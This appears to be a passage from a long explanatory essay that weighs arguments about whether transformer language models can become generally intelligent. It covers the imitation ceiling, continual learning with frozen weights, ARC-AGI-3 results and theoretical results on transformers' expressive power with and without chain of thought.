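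Models can also outperform the people whose data they are trained on, because those people make different mistakes. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on online chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When it played the moves to which it gave the highest probability, it performed at a rating of about 1,500. One weak player's blunder is usually not the move that most weak players would make, so the most probable move is often better than a typical player's move. The effect disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500, apparently because the mistakes in those games were less varied.

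These replies defeat the claim that imitation must stop at human level, but they don't show that a model will get past it, because training can reward an ability that the model is unable to learn. For example, a model would achieve lower loss if it could factor 600-digit numbers, but no known method does that in a feasible time on an ordinary computer, and a model that can't do it will keep predicting the digits of the factors badly. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* notes that language models already beat people at predicting the next token of web text, but that this may be because they know more facts, and that they could still be poor planners. AGI Friday concludes only that there is no clear ceiling.

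A model may also be able to predict something but not use it in its answer. Suppose it has worked out how the new disease develops and is asked to write a doctor's opinion from the first week of the outbreak. The most probable text is then a confused doctor's opinion. Post-training is meant to get the model to give its own best answer instead.

The ceiling argument is about imitation, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it, and September's Navier–Stokes proof was new to everyone. But for an essay or a business plan, the reward usually comes from people's judgments or from a network trained to predict them. People can often recognize work that is better than their own, but a model gets no reward for an improvement that its judges can't see.

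## "Fixed capability": what a model can learn after training

Because developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, many critics conclude that its capability is fixed too. They argue that a system that never gets better at anything can't be generally intelligent.

"Its capability is fixed" can mean that the model's weights don't change during use, that the set of things the system can do doesn't grow, or that there is a limit no further training could raise. The first is true of most current models, and people often treat it as proof of the other two claims.

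Freezing a model's weights does not fix what it can do. A processor's circuits don't change after it leaves the factory, but it can run programs its designers never saw because those programs are stored in memory, which can change. Similarly, a model with frozen weights responds differently to the same question depending on what else is in its context. The developer can also resume training, so frozen weights don't set a permanent limit on the model's capability.

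But someone has to write the processor's programs, which the comparison leaves out. If people had to put every new skill into a model's context, the system would learn only what people taught it. The serious dispute is about whether a model with frozen weights can pick up new skills for itself, how large those skills can be, and whether they last.

### Learning from the context

OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt is "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 →", a good model answers 21, because doubling and adding one fits both examples. The model's weights don't change; its attention layers draw on the examples while computing the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Nested Learning* (2025) defines broadly as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

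The model might only be recognizing a task it already knew. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that when the pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model can, under mild assumptions, efficiently learn any of those tasks from examples in its context. They also found that in this setting the model is identifying the task more than learning it.

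An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the right task accounts for one in 1,000 of the training texts, and each example in the prompt is eight times as likely under that task as under the others. By Bayes' rule, every example multiplies the odds by eight:

odds after n examples = (1/999) × 8ⁿ

Five examples bring the odds to about 33 to 1, or a probability of 97%. A task missing from the mixture starts with odds of zero, and no number of examples can raise them. But a real model may not be choosing from a list of whole tasks. It might build a new task from familiar parts, such as doubling and adding one.

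*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and tests its limits. The tests control for memorization, pretraining, the wording of the prompt, and differences between the examples and the questions. When a prompt contained many examples, the choice of model and the wording of the task made little difference. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to shifts in the data, especially when they used chain of thought. Their accuracy also varied between formally similar tasks.

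De Wynter concludes that producing text token by token is not a robust way to learn. This is a reasonable conclusion about the models tested, but extending it to every model that produces text this way would require a reason why training can't make such learning more robust.

### Whether a frozen network can imitate a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest case that frozen weights matter. He imagines training a transformer on the play of DeepMind's deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games from random starting weights. The transformer learns to predict the program's next move from a million steps of practice at Breakout, over which the program goes from hopeless to expert. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving as the Q-network did.

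Byrnes thinks not, for these reasons:

1. Learning in the full sense permanently changes the learner. It adds new concepts, later ones build on earlier ones, and the learner can become an expert without an expert to copy.
2. A frozen transformer would have to reproduce all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context.
3. Activations can imitate the learner at one stage, or perhaps a few steps of its learning, but not millions of steps of a different learning algorithm.
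4. In practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run them and actually change the weights.

Byrnes concludes that imitation can't produce a system that keeps learning. An idealized imitator that considered every possible program could produce one, since the Q-network's own learning algorithm is one of those programs. But training a transformer searches only what transformers can compute and finds the closest match. Byrnes says that running the network 10,000 times with chain of thought wouldn't change this.

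Byrnes's human example is a man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from the training data. He also thinks that a model with a textbook of a wholly new science in its context could not understand, criticize and extend that science.

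By a rough calculation, the context has much less room for information than the weights. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million-token context holds at most about 2 megabytes. A fairly small model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 8,000 times as much. The textbook would still fit in the context, since a million tokens is over 2,000 pages, but it is unclear what the model could do with it.

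One of several objections from readers was that current models have also had reinforcement learning, so an argument about imitation doesn't cover them. Byrnes admitted that he had been sloppy in moving between claims, and defended the broader claim that no kind of training can teach a frozen network to keep learning in this way. His premise that someone has to run the steps supports that conclusion because it doesn't mention imitation, but the whole argument then depends on that premise.

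Another objection came from research on in-context reinforcement learning. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of other programs improving at simple tasks. They reported that, with its weights frozen, it improved by trial and error at new tasks of the same kind. Byrnes has read three papers in this area and thinks the idea doesn't really work and that the papers oversell it. Even if the results are sound, the tasks were small and the new ones resembled the old ones. The results would show that a frozen network can imitate some learning, but far less than a person does over a 20-year career.

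The claim that someone has to run the steps has another problem, which is that a frozen model doesn't need to retrace another learner's path to reach the same skill. It might get there by reasoning, running experiments and writing down the results. A model working this way may stop making progress long before a person would, but Byrnes has only intuitions about this and no proof.

His argument, if it succeeds, rules out general intelligence only for systems whose weights never change. He doesn't claim that language models can't reach superintelligence. If a program collected what a model had worked out and trained the model on it, he would call that real continual learning, meaning lasting gains from experience after deployment. He doubts that a closed group of models could improve itself this way for long, but he doesn't argue the point.

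### A changed rule at the office

Suppose an office manager tells a model on Monday that invoices over $5,000 now need two signatures. The company's older documents still require only one. On Friday, in a new conversation, an employee asks whether Dana can approve a $7,200 invoice alone. The right answer is no, and there are several ways to make the new rule available to the model in that conversation.

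**A longer context.** If everyone stays in the same conversation, the model can still read Monday's message. When the context fills up, many agents replace its older parts with a summary, and the rule is kept only if the summary includes it. The model loses the rule when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

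**Notes and databases.** An agent can save the rule to a file and, on Friday, either load the whole file or search it for relevant notes. The saved note mentions invoices and signatures, but the employee asked about approving a bill, so the search has to match meanings as well as words. If the search also returns the old rule, the model has to determine which is newer. These steps are not especially hard, and human offices also rely on written rules.

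Skills are harder to write down. In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. The teacher lets each student try once, sends them away at the first mistake, and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough to teach someone to play this way. Byrnes makes a similar distinction between information, which a database can hold, and knowledge, which changes how someone thinks. One of his readers found the distinction arbitrary, and asked why a model that filled a database with the contents of 1,000 unwritten textbooks wouldn't have learned anything.

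**Retraining.** The developer can train the model further on text that contains the new rule. Training on new text alone tends to erase older abilities. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and developers reduce it by mixing in older text. A public model's next update might be months away, and companies don't want their internal rules in a model that everyone uses.

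The company could instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for its own use. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they have 65,536 together, about 0.4% as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a small change, though turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an absurd number of notes.

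**Weights that change in use.** Google's Titans design adds a small memory network, M, that keeps learning while the model reads. It turns each piece of input into a key k and a value v, and measures how badly the memory predicts one from the other:

surprise = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The memory network then adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the surprise, while older memories slowly fade. If the new signature rule is surprising, it causes a large adjustment, and the model can retrieve the rule to answer Friday's question if the company's copy of M has been kept. Keeping a separate copy for every customer is expensive, because providers save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

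The Titans team later designed Hope, in which different blocks of weights change at different speeds. They put such blocks into a Llama model with about 8 billion weights and had it learn two languages that have little written material, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, learning Kalamang badly damaged the model's Manchu. With three speeds of memory, the model kept nearly all its Manchu. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this wasn't a breakthrough and probably only made the model "forget a little bit less".

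Changing a model's weights after training doesn't require a new design. This matters because Titans and Hope may not count as transformers, so someone who holds that no transformer can become AGI could set them aside. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, which used visual puzzles, the best systems trained briefly on each new puzzle before answering it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this approach, called test-time training, reached 53.5% on the competition's private puzzles.

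### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating a model, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. In one test, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. For each of the three intervals between copies, they gave the model 500 facts that had changed, then tested it on those facts and on others that had not changed. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

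GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions without changing its weights, did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, lost more on unchanged facts, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, avoided that trade-off, but its average gain was only 1.6 points.

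The ranking changed when the model had to learn three unrelated skills in turn: software tool use, financial question answering, and biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three.

Experience helped more in a test with a Gmail-like app, where each step depended on what the agent had done before. A playbook of written advice from earlier attempts raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed no three-step tasks before it was trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts. Afterward, it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step tasks.

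The study concludes that rewriting prompts isn't enough in most of these settings and that some changes have to be made in the weights. This partly supports Byrnes, but none of the eight methods stored the changed facts in a database and looked them up, which is the obvious remedy for the signature rule. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and the researchers turned off its reasoning mode. Changing the weights often went badly too, so the results give little reason to think unfreezing a model is enough by itself.

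In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded the instructions for a command-line agent from 5 lines to 195 over two rounds. Many of the additions were lessons for one named task, with exact file paths and error messages. These are useful if the same task comes back, but they are far from a new way of thinking about computers.

### Speed of learning, and ARC-AGI-3

Another argument is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that current systems learn thousands of times too slowly. This argument would apply even to a model whose weights changed every night.

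The standard example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. It first trained on human games and then, by one critic's estimate, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times as fast. Training on more data can't always make up for slower learning, because the data may be scarce. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and a situation that arose this morning has produced hardly any data. The critic adds that a professional who lost a short match to AlphaStar could study how it plays and win a longer one, because AlphaStar wouldn't adapt.

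The 60,000 years measure how much experience AlphaStar needed in training. For an office worker, the more relevant number is how much experience an already trained system needs to learn the next skill. In-context learning sometimes takes only a few examples, but it is hard to know whether the skill is new to the model.

ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments described in the second section, measures this. Each environment is a game on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, with a few possible actions. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished.

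The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a typical successful person:

level score = (person's actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the person to complete a level scores 25% on it. The test stops a system at five times the person's number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 4%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score among leading models when the test launched in March 2026. It scored 0.50%, which means it rarely got past the early levels.

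By November the best systems had finished nearly everything, under one of two setups:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize. For the other models, the standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and ARC Prize lists the adapted scores.

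The setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of hidden chain of thought before it acts. The standard setup discards that reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its visible reply. The adapted setup keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Both setups use the same weights, and neither changes them.

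So the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is mostly due to the model losing its train of thought. The results for GPT-6 Astra support this reading. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort and used about half as many tokens on games it solved in both setups. A model that couldn't work out the rules wouldn't gain much from remembering its failed attempts.

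Outside help can also inflate a score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes hand-built strategies that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In that case, people had supplied much of the skill. The adapted setup uses general features for managing long contexts and gives no advice about the games, so the 100% is fair evidence of what the whole system can do. The 70.3% is better for comparing models under equal conditions. ARC Prize now reports both because they measure different things.

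These results count against the argument from speed. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient even at games that machines could solve, but GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical person. At least one frozen model can therefore learn some unfamiliar things faster than people do, unless it had already practiced on very similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate such games in bulk for training, and no one can tell from a score whether they did.

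Results on these games do little to weaken Byrnes's argument, because people finish most of them within minutes, the rules never change partway through, and nothing learned in one game has to last until the next. A test of his claim would need to run for months and require concepts that build on one another.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

According to Transformer, in June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models and did not expect a solution within the next few years. In an interview the following month, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast.

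By the summer of 2026, Dwarkesh Patel was paying more attention to mathematics. The description of his June interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), presents mathematics as a concrete preview of AI progress in other fields. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

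That progress doesn't show that models can learn on the job. A proof can be checked at once, and much of what a mathematician learns in training is available as text. An employee who spends three years learning how a company really works can't check their conclusions as quickly, and much of what they learn isn't written down. But someone can believe that continual learning is still unsolved and also expect AI researchers, human or artificial, to solve it soon. Whether progress in mathematics is a good guide to how soon they will solve it depends partly on how quickly they can test new methods, and a method for learning over months may take months to test.

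## What the architecture can compute

A transformer's architecture might rule out some abilities whatever its weights, in which case changing the weights every night could not provide them. A single-layer perceptron, for example, cannot compute XOR with any weights. Theorists call the set of functions that an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights its expressive power. They have proved a good deal about the expressive power of transformers, which depends mostly on whether the model has to reply at once or can write out intermediate steps first.

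### Circuits and depth

Most of these proofs compare transformers with circuits. A circuit takes bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

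Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n takes a family of circuits, one per length. Complexity classes group problems by how fast those circuits have to grow with n. In the three circuit classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs, and NOT gates | Checking whether every bit is 1 |
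| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Telling whether the number of 1s is odd |
| NC1 | Circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n | Evaluating a formula made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" |
| P | Ordinary programs whose running time is at most a fixed power of n | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Majority gates are useful for counting. With the right number of constant 0s or 1s added to its inputs, a majority gate tests whether at least k bits are 1. A circuit can then test whether the number of 1s is odd. It checks, for every odd k at once, whether at least k bits are 1 but not k + 1, and outputs 1 if any check succeeds. This takes only a few layers, however many bits there are. TC0 also contains multiplication, division and sorting (*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, 2025).

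Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but not that NC1, or even P, is larger than TC0. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Most theorists expect TC0 and P to differ, because otherwise every reasonably fast program could run in a constant number of parallel steps, but they are a long way from a proof. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), the best general bounds rule out only constant-depth circuits in which the number of wires grows barely faster than n.

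### One pass through the layers

A transformer has the same number of layers however long the prompt is. If a constant-depth circuit can compute each layer, stacking those circuits gives a constant-depth circuit for the whole forward pass.

Most of a layer's work is arithmetic on the numbers at a single position, which can run in parallel across positions. Attention is harder because it may have to average values from all n positions. Circuits with majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth if the numbers aren't too long. Researchers usually assume that each number has on the order of log n bits. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, so each number can have some fixed multiple of 20 bits, which is enough to identify any position or add up a quantity over all of them.

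Under these assumptions, a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. If the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, the transformer can no longer spread its attention evenly over a long text, and it can solve only problems in AC0. With unlimited precision the proof fails, but no chip can store infinitely long numbers. The TC0 bound is close to exact, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can grow with the input.

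If the standard conjectures hold, a transformer cannot solve some problems in a single pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives several examples, including determining whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another, and simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed number of states and changes state with each symbol it reads.

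### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the cups in two positions.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterward |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state machine can track them through any number of swaps. But a transformer that reads a list of n swaps and must give the final arrangement in a single pass faces a problem as hard as any in NC1. This follows from a result David Barrington proved in 1989. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that very simple circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a series of rearrangements of five objects. If one transformer could give the final arrangement in a single pass for lists of any length, TC0 would equal NC1. The argument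 fails with four cups because constant-depth circuits with majority gates can track four.

A model needs the same kind of tracking to follow who has the keys in a story, work out a chess position from a list of moves, or predict what a program will print.

This result depends on allowing sequences of swaps of any length. A transformer can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20. If each round needs two layers, a transformer with 40 layers and the right weights could handle a million swaps in a single pass. The theorem and the conjecture together imply that every fixed transformer fails at some length, but that length could be greater than the model's context. The theorem doesn't explain why a trained model might lose track after 30 swaps. Training probably didn't find the weights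 that would have worked.

The task becomes easy if the model writes down each arrangement. It can then produce the next arrangement in a single pass, using only the latest one and the next swap. The number of layers no longer limits how many swaps the model can follow, but the context length still does.

### What written steps add

To measure how much chain of thought adds in general, theorists compare it with a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a strip of tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. It is slow but can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Let TIME(r) be the problems that a Turing machine solves in about r steps, and CoT(r) the problems that a transformer solves after writing about r intermediate tokens. Both r and the input length n can grow. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

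TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ roughly TIME(r² + n²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and "roughly" ignores logarithmic factors.

For the left half, the transformer writes one token per step of the machine, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way the head moved. The tape isn't stored, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol now under the head. It adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and copies the symbol written then. For the right half, a Turing machine imitates the transformer. Each new token may draw on all the earlier ones, so the machine must make on the order of (n + r)² comparisons.

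The number of tokens therefore matters a great deal:

| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every finite-state problem, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P |
| No limit | Everything that any computer can |

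The positive results in the middle rows assume a slightly idealized transformer. Its attention averages evenly over the best-matching positions instead of using softmax, and its normalization is slightly more flexible than usual. Early proofs of the last row, Turing completeness, also assumed unlimited precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof covers softmax attention with about log n bits of precision.

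If a computer program can do a task, then some transformer with enough chain of thought can do it too. This is a serious problem for arguments from expressive power for claim (c), that no transformer will become AGI however anyone trains it. A skeptic who makes such an argument but allows chain of thought has to argue that general intelligence isn't computable, as Penrose does, and that would rule out AGI in every computer program.

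### No fixed allowance is enough

Chain of thought has limits of its own, and one of them needs no unproved conjecture. In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

for every ε greater than zero and every reasonable r that is at least n. The symbol ⊊ means that the first class is contained in the second and is strictly smaller. For example, some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n.

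A weaker version follows from earlier results. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that Turing machines can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Since transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with limited overhead, transformers must also be able to solve more problems when given sufficiently more tokens. This argument shows that transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ tokens than with n, but it is too crude to show the same for n² tokens.

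Le and colleagues close the gap with a technique called padding. They assume, for contradiction, that n² tokens are no more useful than n. They then take any problem that a transformer can solve with n³ tokens and add filler symbols to its input until the input has length N = n^1.5. Since n³ = N², the assumption implies that some transformer can solve the padded problem with about N tokens. Another transformer can start from the original input, write the filler itself, and then do the same calculation, using about n^1.5 tokens in total. That is less than n², so n³ tokens are no more useful than n² either. Repeating the argument extends the supposed equality from n³ to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the weaker version.

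The hard part was getting a transformer to ignore the filler at the right moments. The usual proof for Turing machines has one machine simulate another and then give the opposite answer. Le and colleagues avoided this method because it is unclear what it would mean for one transformer to take another as input.

So no fixed limit of this kind on a model's reasoning is enough for every solvable problem. The same is true of fixed time limits on Turing machines, so this impossibility result isn't specific to transformers.

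### Gemini as a general-purpose computer

Most of these theorems are about weights someone could choose in principle. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) wanted a result about an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its existing weights.

They started with a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. This one has only 15 states and two tape symbols. They converted it into a list of 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each rule specifies what to add to the end of a long string when a two-symbol window contains a particular pair. The window moves forward one symbol after every step, so it eventually reaches what earlier steps added, and the string works like a queue.

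Schuurmans and colleagues gave Gemini a fixed prompt containing the rules, followed by only two symbols from the string. They added its answer to the end of the string, moved the two-symbol window along by one, and called the model again with the same fixed prompt. An ordinary chatbot doesn't generate text this way. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one. Without those rules, the string could never grow and the system would no longer be universal.

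The researchers turned off the randomness in Gemini's choice of tokens and tested it on all 2,027 rules, and it applied every one correctly. These tests were enough for a proof about calculations of any length, because the model's prompt at each step is always one of the same 2,027.

The result is sound, but it shows less about Gemini than its conclusion, that Gemini is "a general purpose computer", might suggest. The string is the computer's memory and sits outside the model, which only has to act as a table with 2,027 entries. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that even a 4-gram model is universal if it generates text in this way. The usual limit on n-gram models doesn't apply, because here the window passes over the entire string. They also conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer even before training, and that training only makes its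 behavior understandable to people. They call this conjecture "admittedly extreme" and haven't proved it.

The construction is also very slow. Moving the simulated machine's head one place to the left on a string of n symbols takes 2n runs of Gemini. Moving it one place to the right usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n runs, which is 980,400 for a string of 100 symbols.

### "Not general learners"

Some arguments that transformers cannot reach AGI also rest on theorems. In *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, Chen, Liang and Lin ask whether these models can lead to AGI. Their standard for generality is a universal circuit, which can carry out any circuit in some large class when given that circuit's description.

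They report two limits. A model whose size is at most a fixed power of n can't perform every basic operation on inputs whose length is a fixed power of log n. A model with constant depth and log n precision can't faithfully execute every prompt of complexity n. They suggest that such models do well in practice partly because the models can memorize many cases, and they call for architectures beyond the transformer.

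One would expect the limit on size from simple counting. A yes-or-no operation on k bits amounts to a table of 2^k answers. For k = 60, a typical table can't be compressed much below its full size of about 10^18 bits. A human brain has perhaps 10^15 synapses, so people can't perform every such operation either. If humans have general intelligence, then it can't require this ability.

Executing prompts is a more relevant test, but the result depends on two assumptions. One is that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve, which is likely but unproved. The other is that the model answers in a single pass, since "constant depth" describes one run of the network. With enough chain of thought, a transformer can solve every problem in P, including evaluating any given circuit, which removes this obstacle without changing the architecture.

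People also fail the test if they have to answer immediately. A neuron takes several milliseconds to fire and recover, so a judgment made in half a second can involve only about 100 sequential steps. Nobody can run a thousand-step program that quickly, though a patient person can do it with a pencil.

Chen and colleagues also make a claim about learning in their title, but the two limits concern what a trained model can carry out. A network might be unable to execute long programs in one pass and still learn new skills quickly, or the reverse. Their result does support the more modest conclusion that a model forced to answer immediately can't carry out arbitrarily long procedures.

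### Real models are finite

Some critics reject the positive theorems altogether. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that transformers aren't Turing complete, even with chain of thought, because their context is finite.

Strictly speaking, a transformer with a limited context window is a very large finite-state machine, not a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape. A model with 131,072 possible tokens and a million-token context can have only about 2^(17 million) different full contexts. If it always chooses the most probable token and runs long enough, it must eventually return to an earlier context, and from then on it repeats itself forever.

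Every physical computer is also finite. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can be in about 2^(128 billion) states, but people don't conclude from this that laptops are unsuitable for running programs. Brains are finite too. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with paper, and its unlimited tape corresponds to an endless supply of paper. An argument that finiteness alone rules out general intelligence in transformers would therefore rule it out in humans as well.

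A critic who insists that real transformers are finite can't rely on the negative theorems either. The claim that one pass can't track five cups is about handling lists of every length. For lists of up to a million swaps, some transformer can do it, as the 40-layer example shows. It would be inconsistent to allow unlimited input for the negative results but hold the positive ones to real context lengths.

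A better practical objection is that the model has to fit the problem and all its reasoning into a context far smaller than a laptop's memory. An agent can keep material in files, much as Schuurmans and colleagues kept their string outside Gemini, but the theorems don't guarantee that a trained model will be good at finding that material again.

### The cost of a universal machine

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* describes an alternate Earth where people argue about whether insertion sort can put long lists in order. Insertion sort places items one by one into a sorted list, and its running time grows with the square of the list's length. A skeptic says it will never sort a million items, learns that somebody has already done it, and then says the same about a billion. The skeptic is wrong each time, because insertion sort works on lists of any length. But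 a billion items take on the order of 10^18 comparisons, while a better method needs about 3 × 10^10, so at some size people will stop paying to run insertion sort.

Chain of thought can be inefficient in a similar way. Writing out the five cups after each of a million swaps would take at least five million tokens, more than a million-token context can hold. An ordinary program could do the job in under a second, and an agent can write and run that program, so the inefficiency hardly matters here. It matters more for a long legal or scientific argument, where nobody knows how to turn the individual steps into code.

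The constructions used to prove universality are also often inefficient. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, point out that earlier constructions for constant-precision transformers had to write a number of tokens proportional to the machine's entire memory for every step they simulated. Their construction needs far fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that, although polynomially many tokens are enough to solve every problem in P, generating that many with a large model is probably impractical.

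### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies one part of this problem, whether a transformer that has learned from short chains of thought will reason correctly in longer ones.

They studied an idealized learner that fits all its training examples and prefers simple solutions. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, this learner is guaranteed to generalize from short examples to longer ones only on problems in TC0, even with chain of thought. Chain of thought still lets a transformer express far more than TC0, but without a guarantee that it will learn those computations from short examples.

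One obstacle is finding the right place in a long text. In the cup example, a model that has written 417 arrangements has to find the 418th swap. Counting that far is hard to learn from short lists, but if every swap has its own label, the model can match labels instead. Kraus and colleagues call these labels signpost tokens. Another obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. To avoid that search, Kraus and colleagues record only the changes. If a cell started at 0 and has gone from 0 to 1 five times and from 1 to 0 four times, it must now hold 1, so the model can work out the value without finding the most recent change.

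With both devices and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, the same idealized learner can provably learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. A real vocabulary can't grow forever, but 100,000 distinct tokens would be enough to label a great many steps.

Kraus and colleagues also ran experiments, because real training differs from the idealized version. Small transformers trained from scratch didn't extend their chains of thought to longer cases when they had to tell odd from even, evaluate true-or-false formulas or keep track of rearrangements. Signposts and records of changes helped. Using similar formatting in prompts also improved the answers of three existing language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights.

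## Whether human-level ability can be learned from data in feasible time

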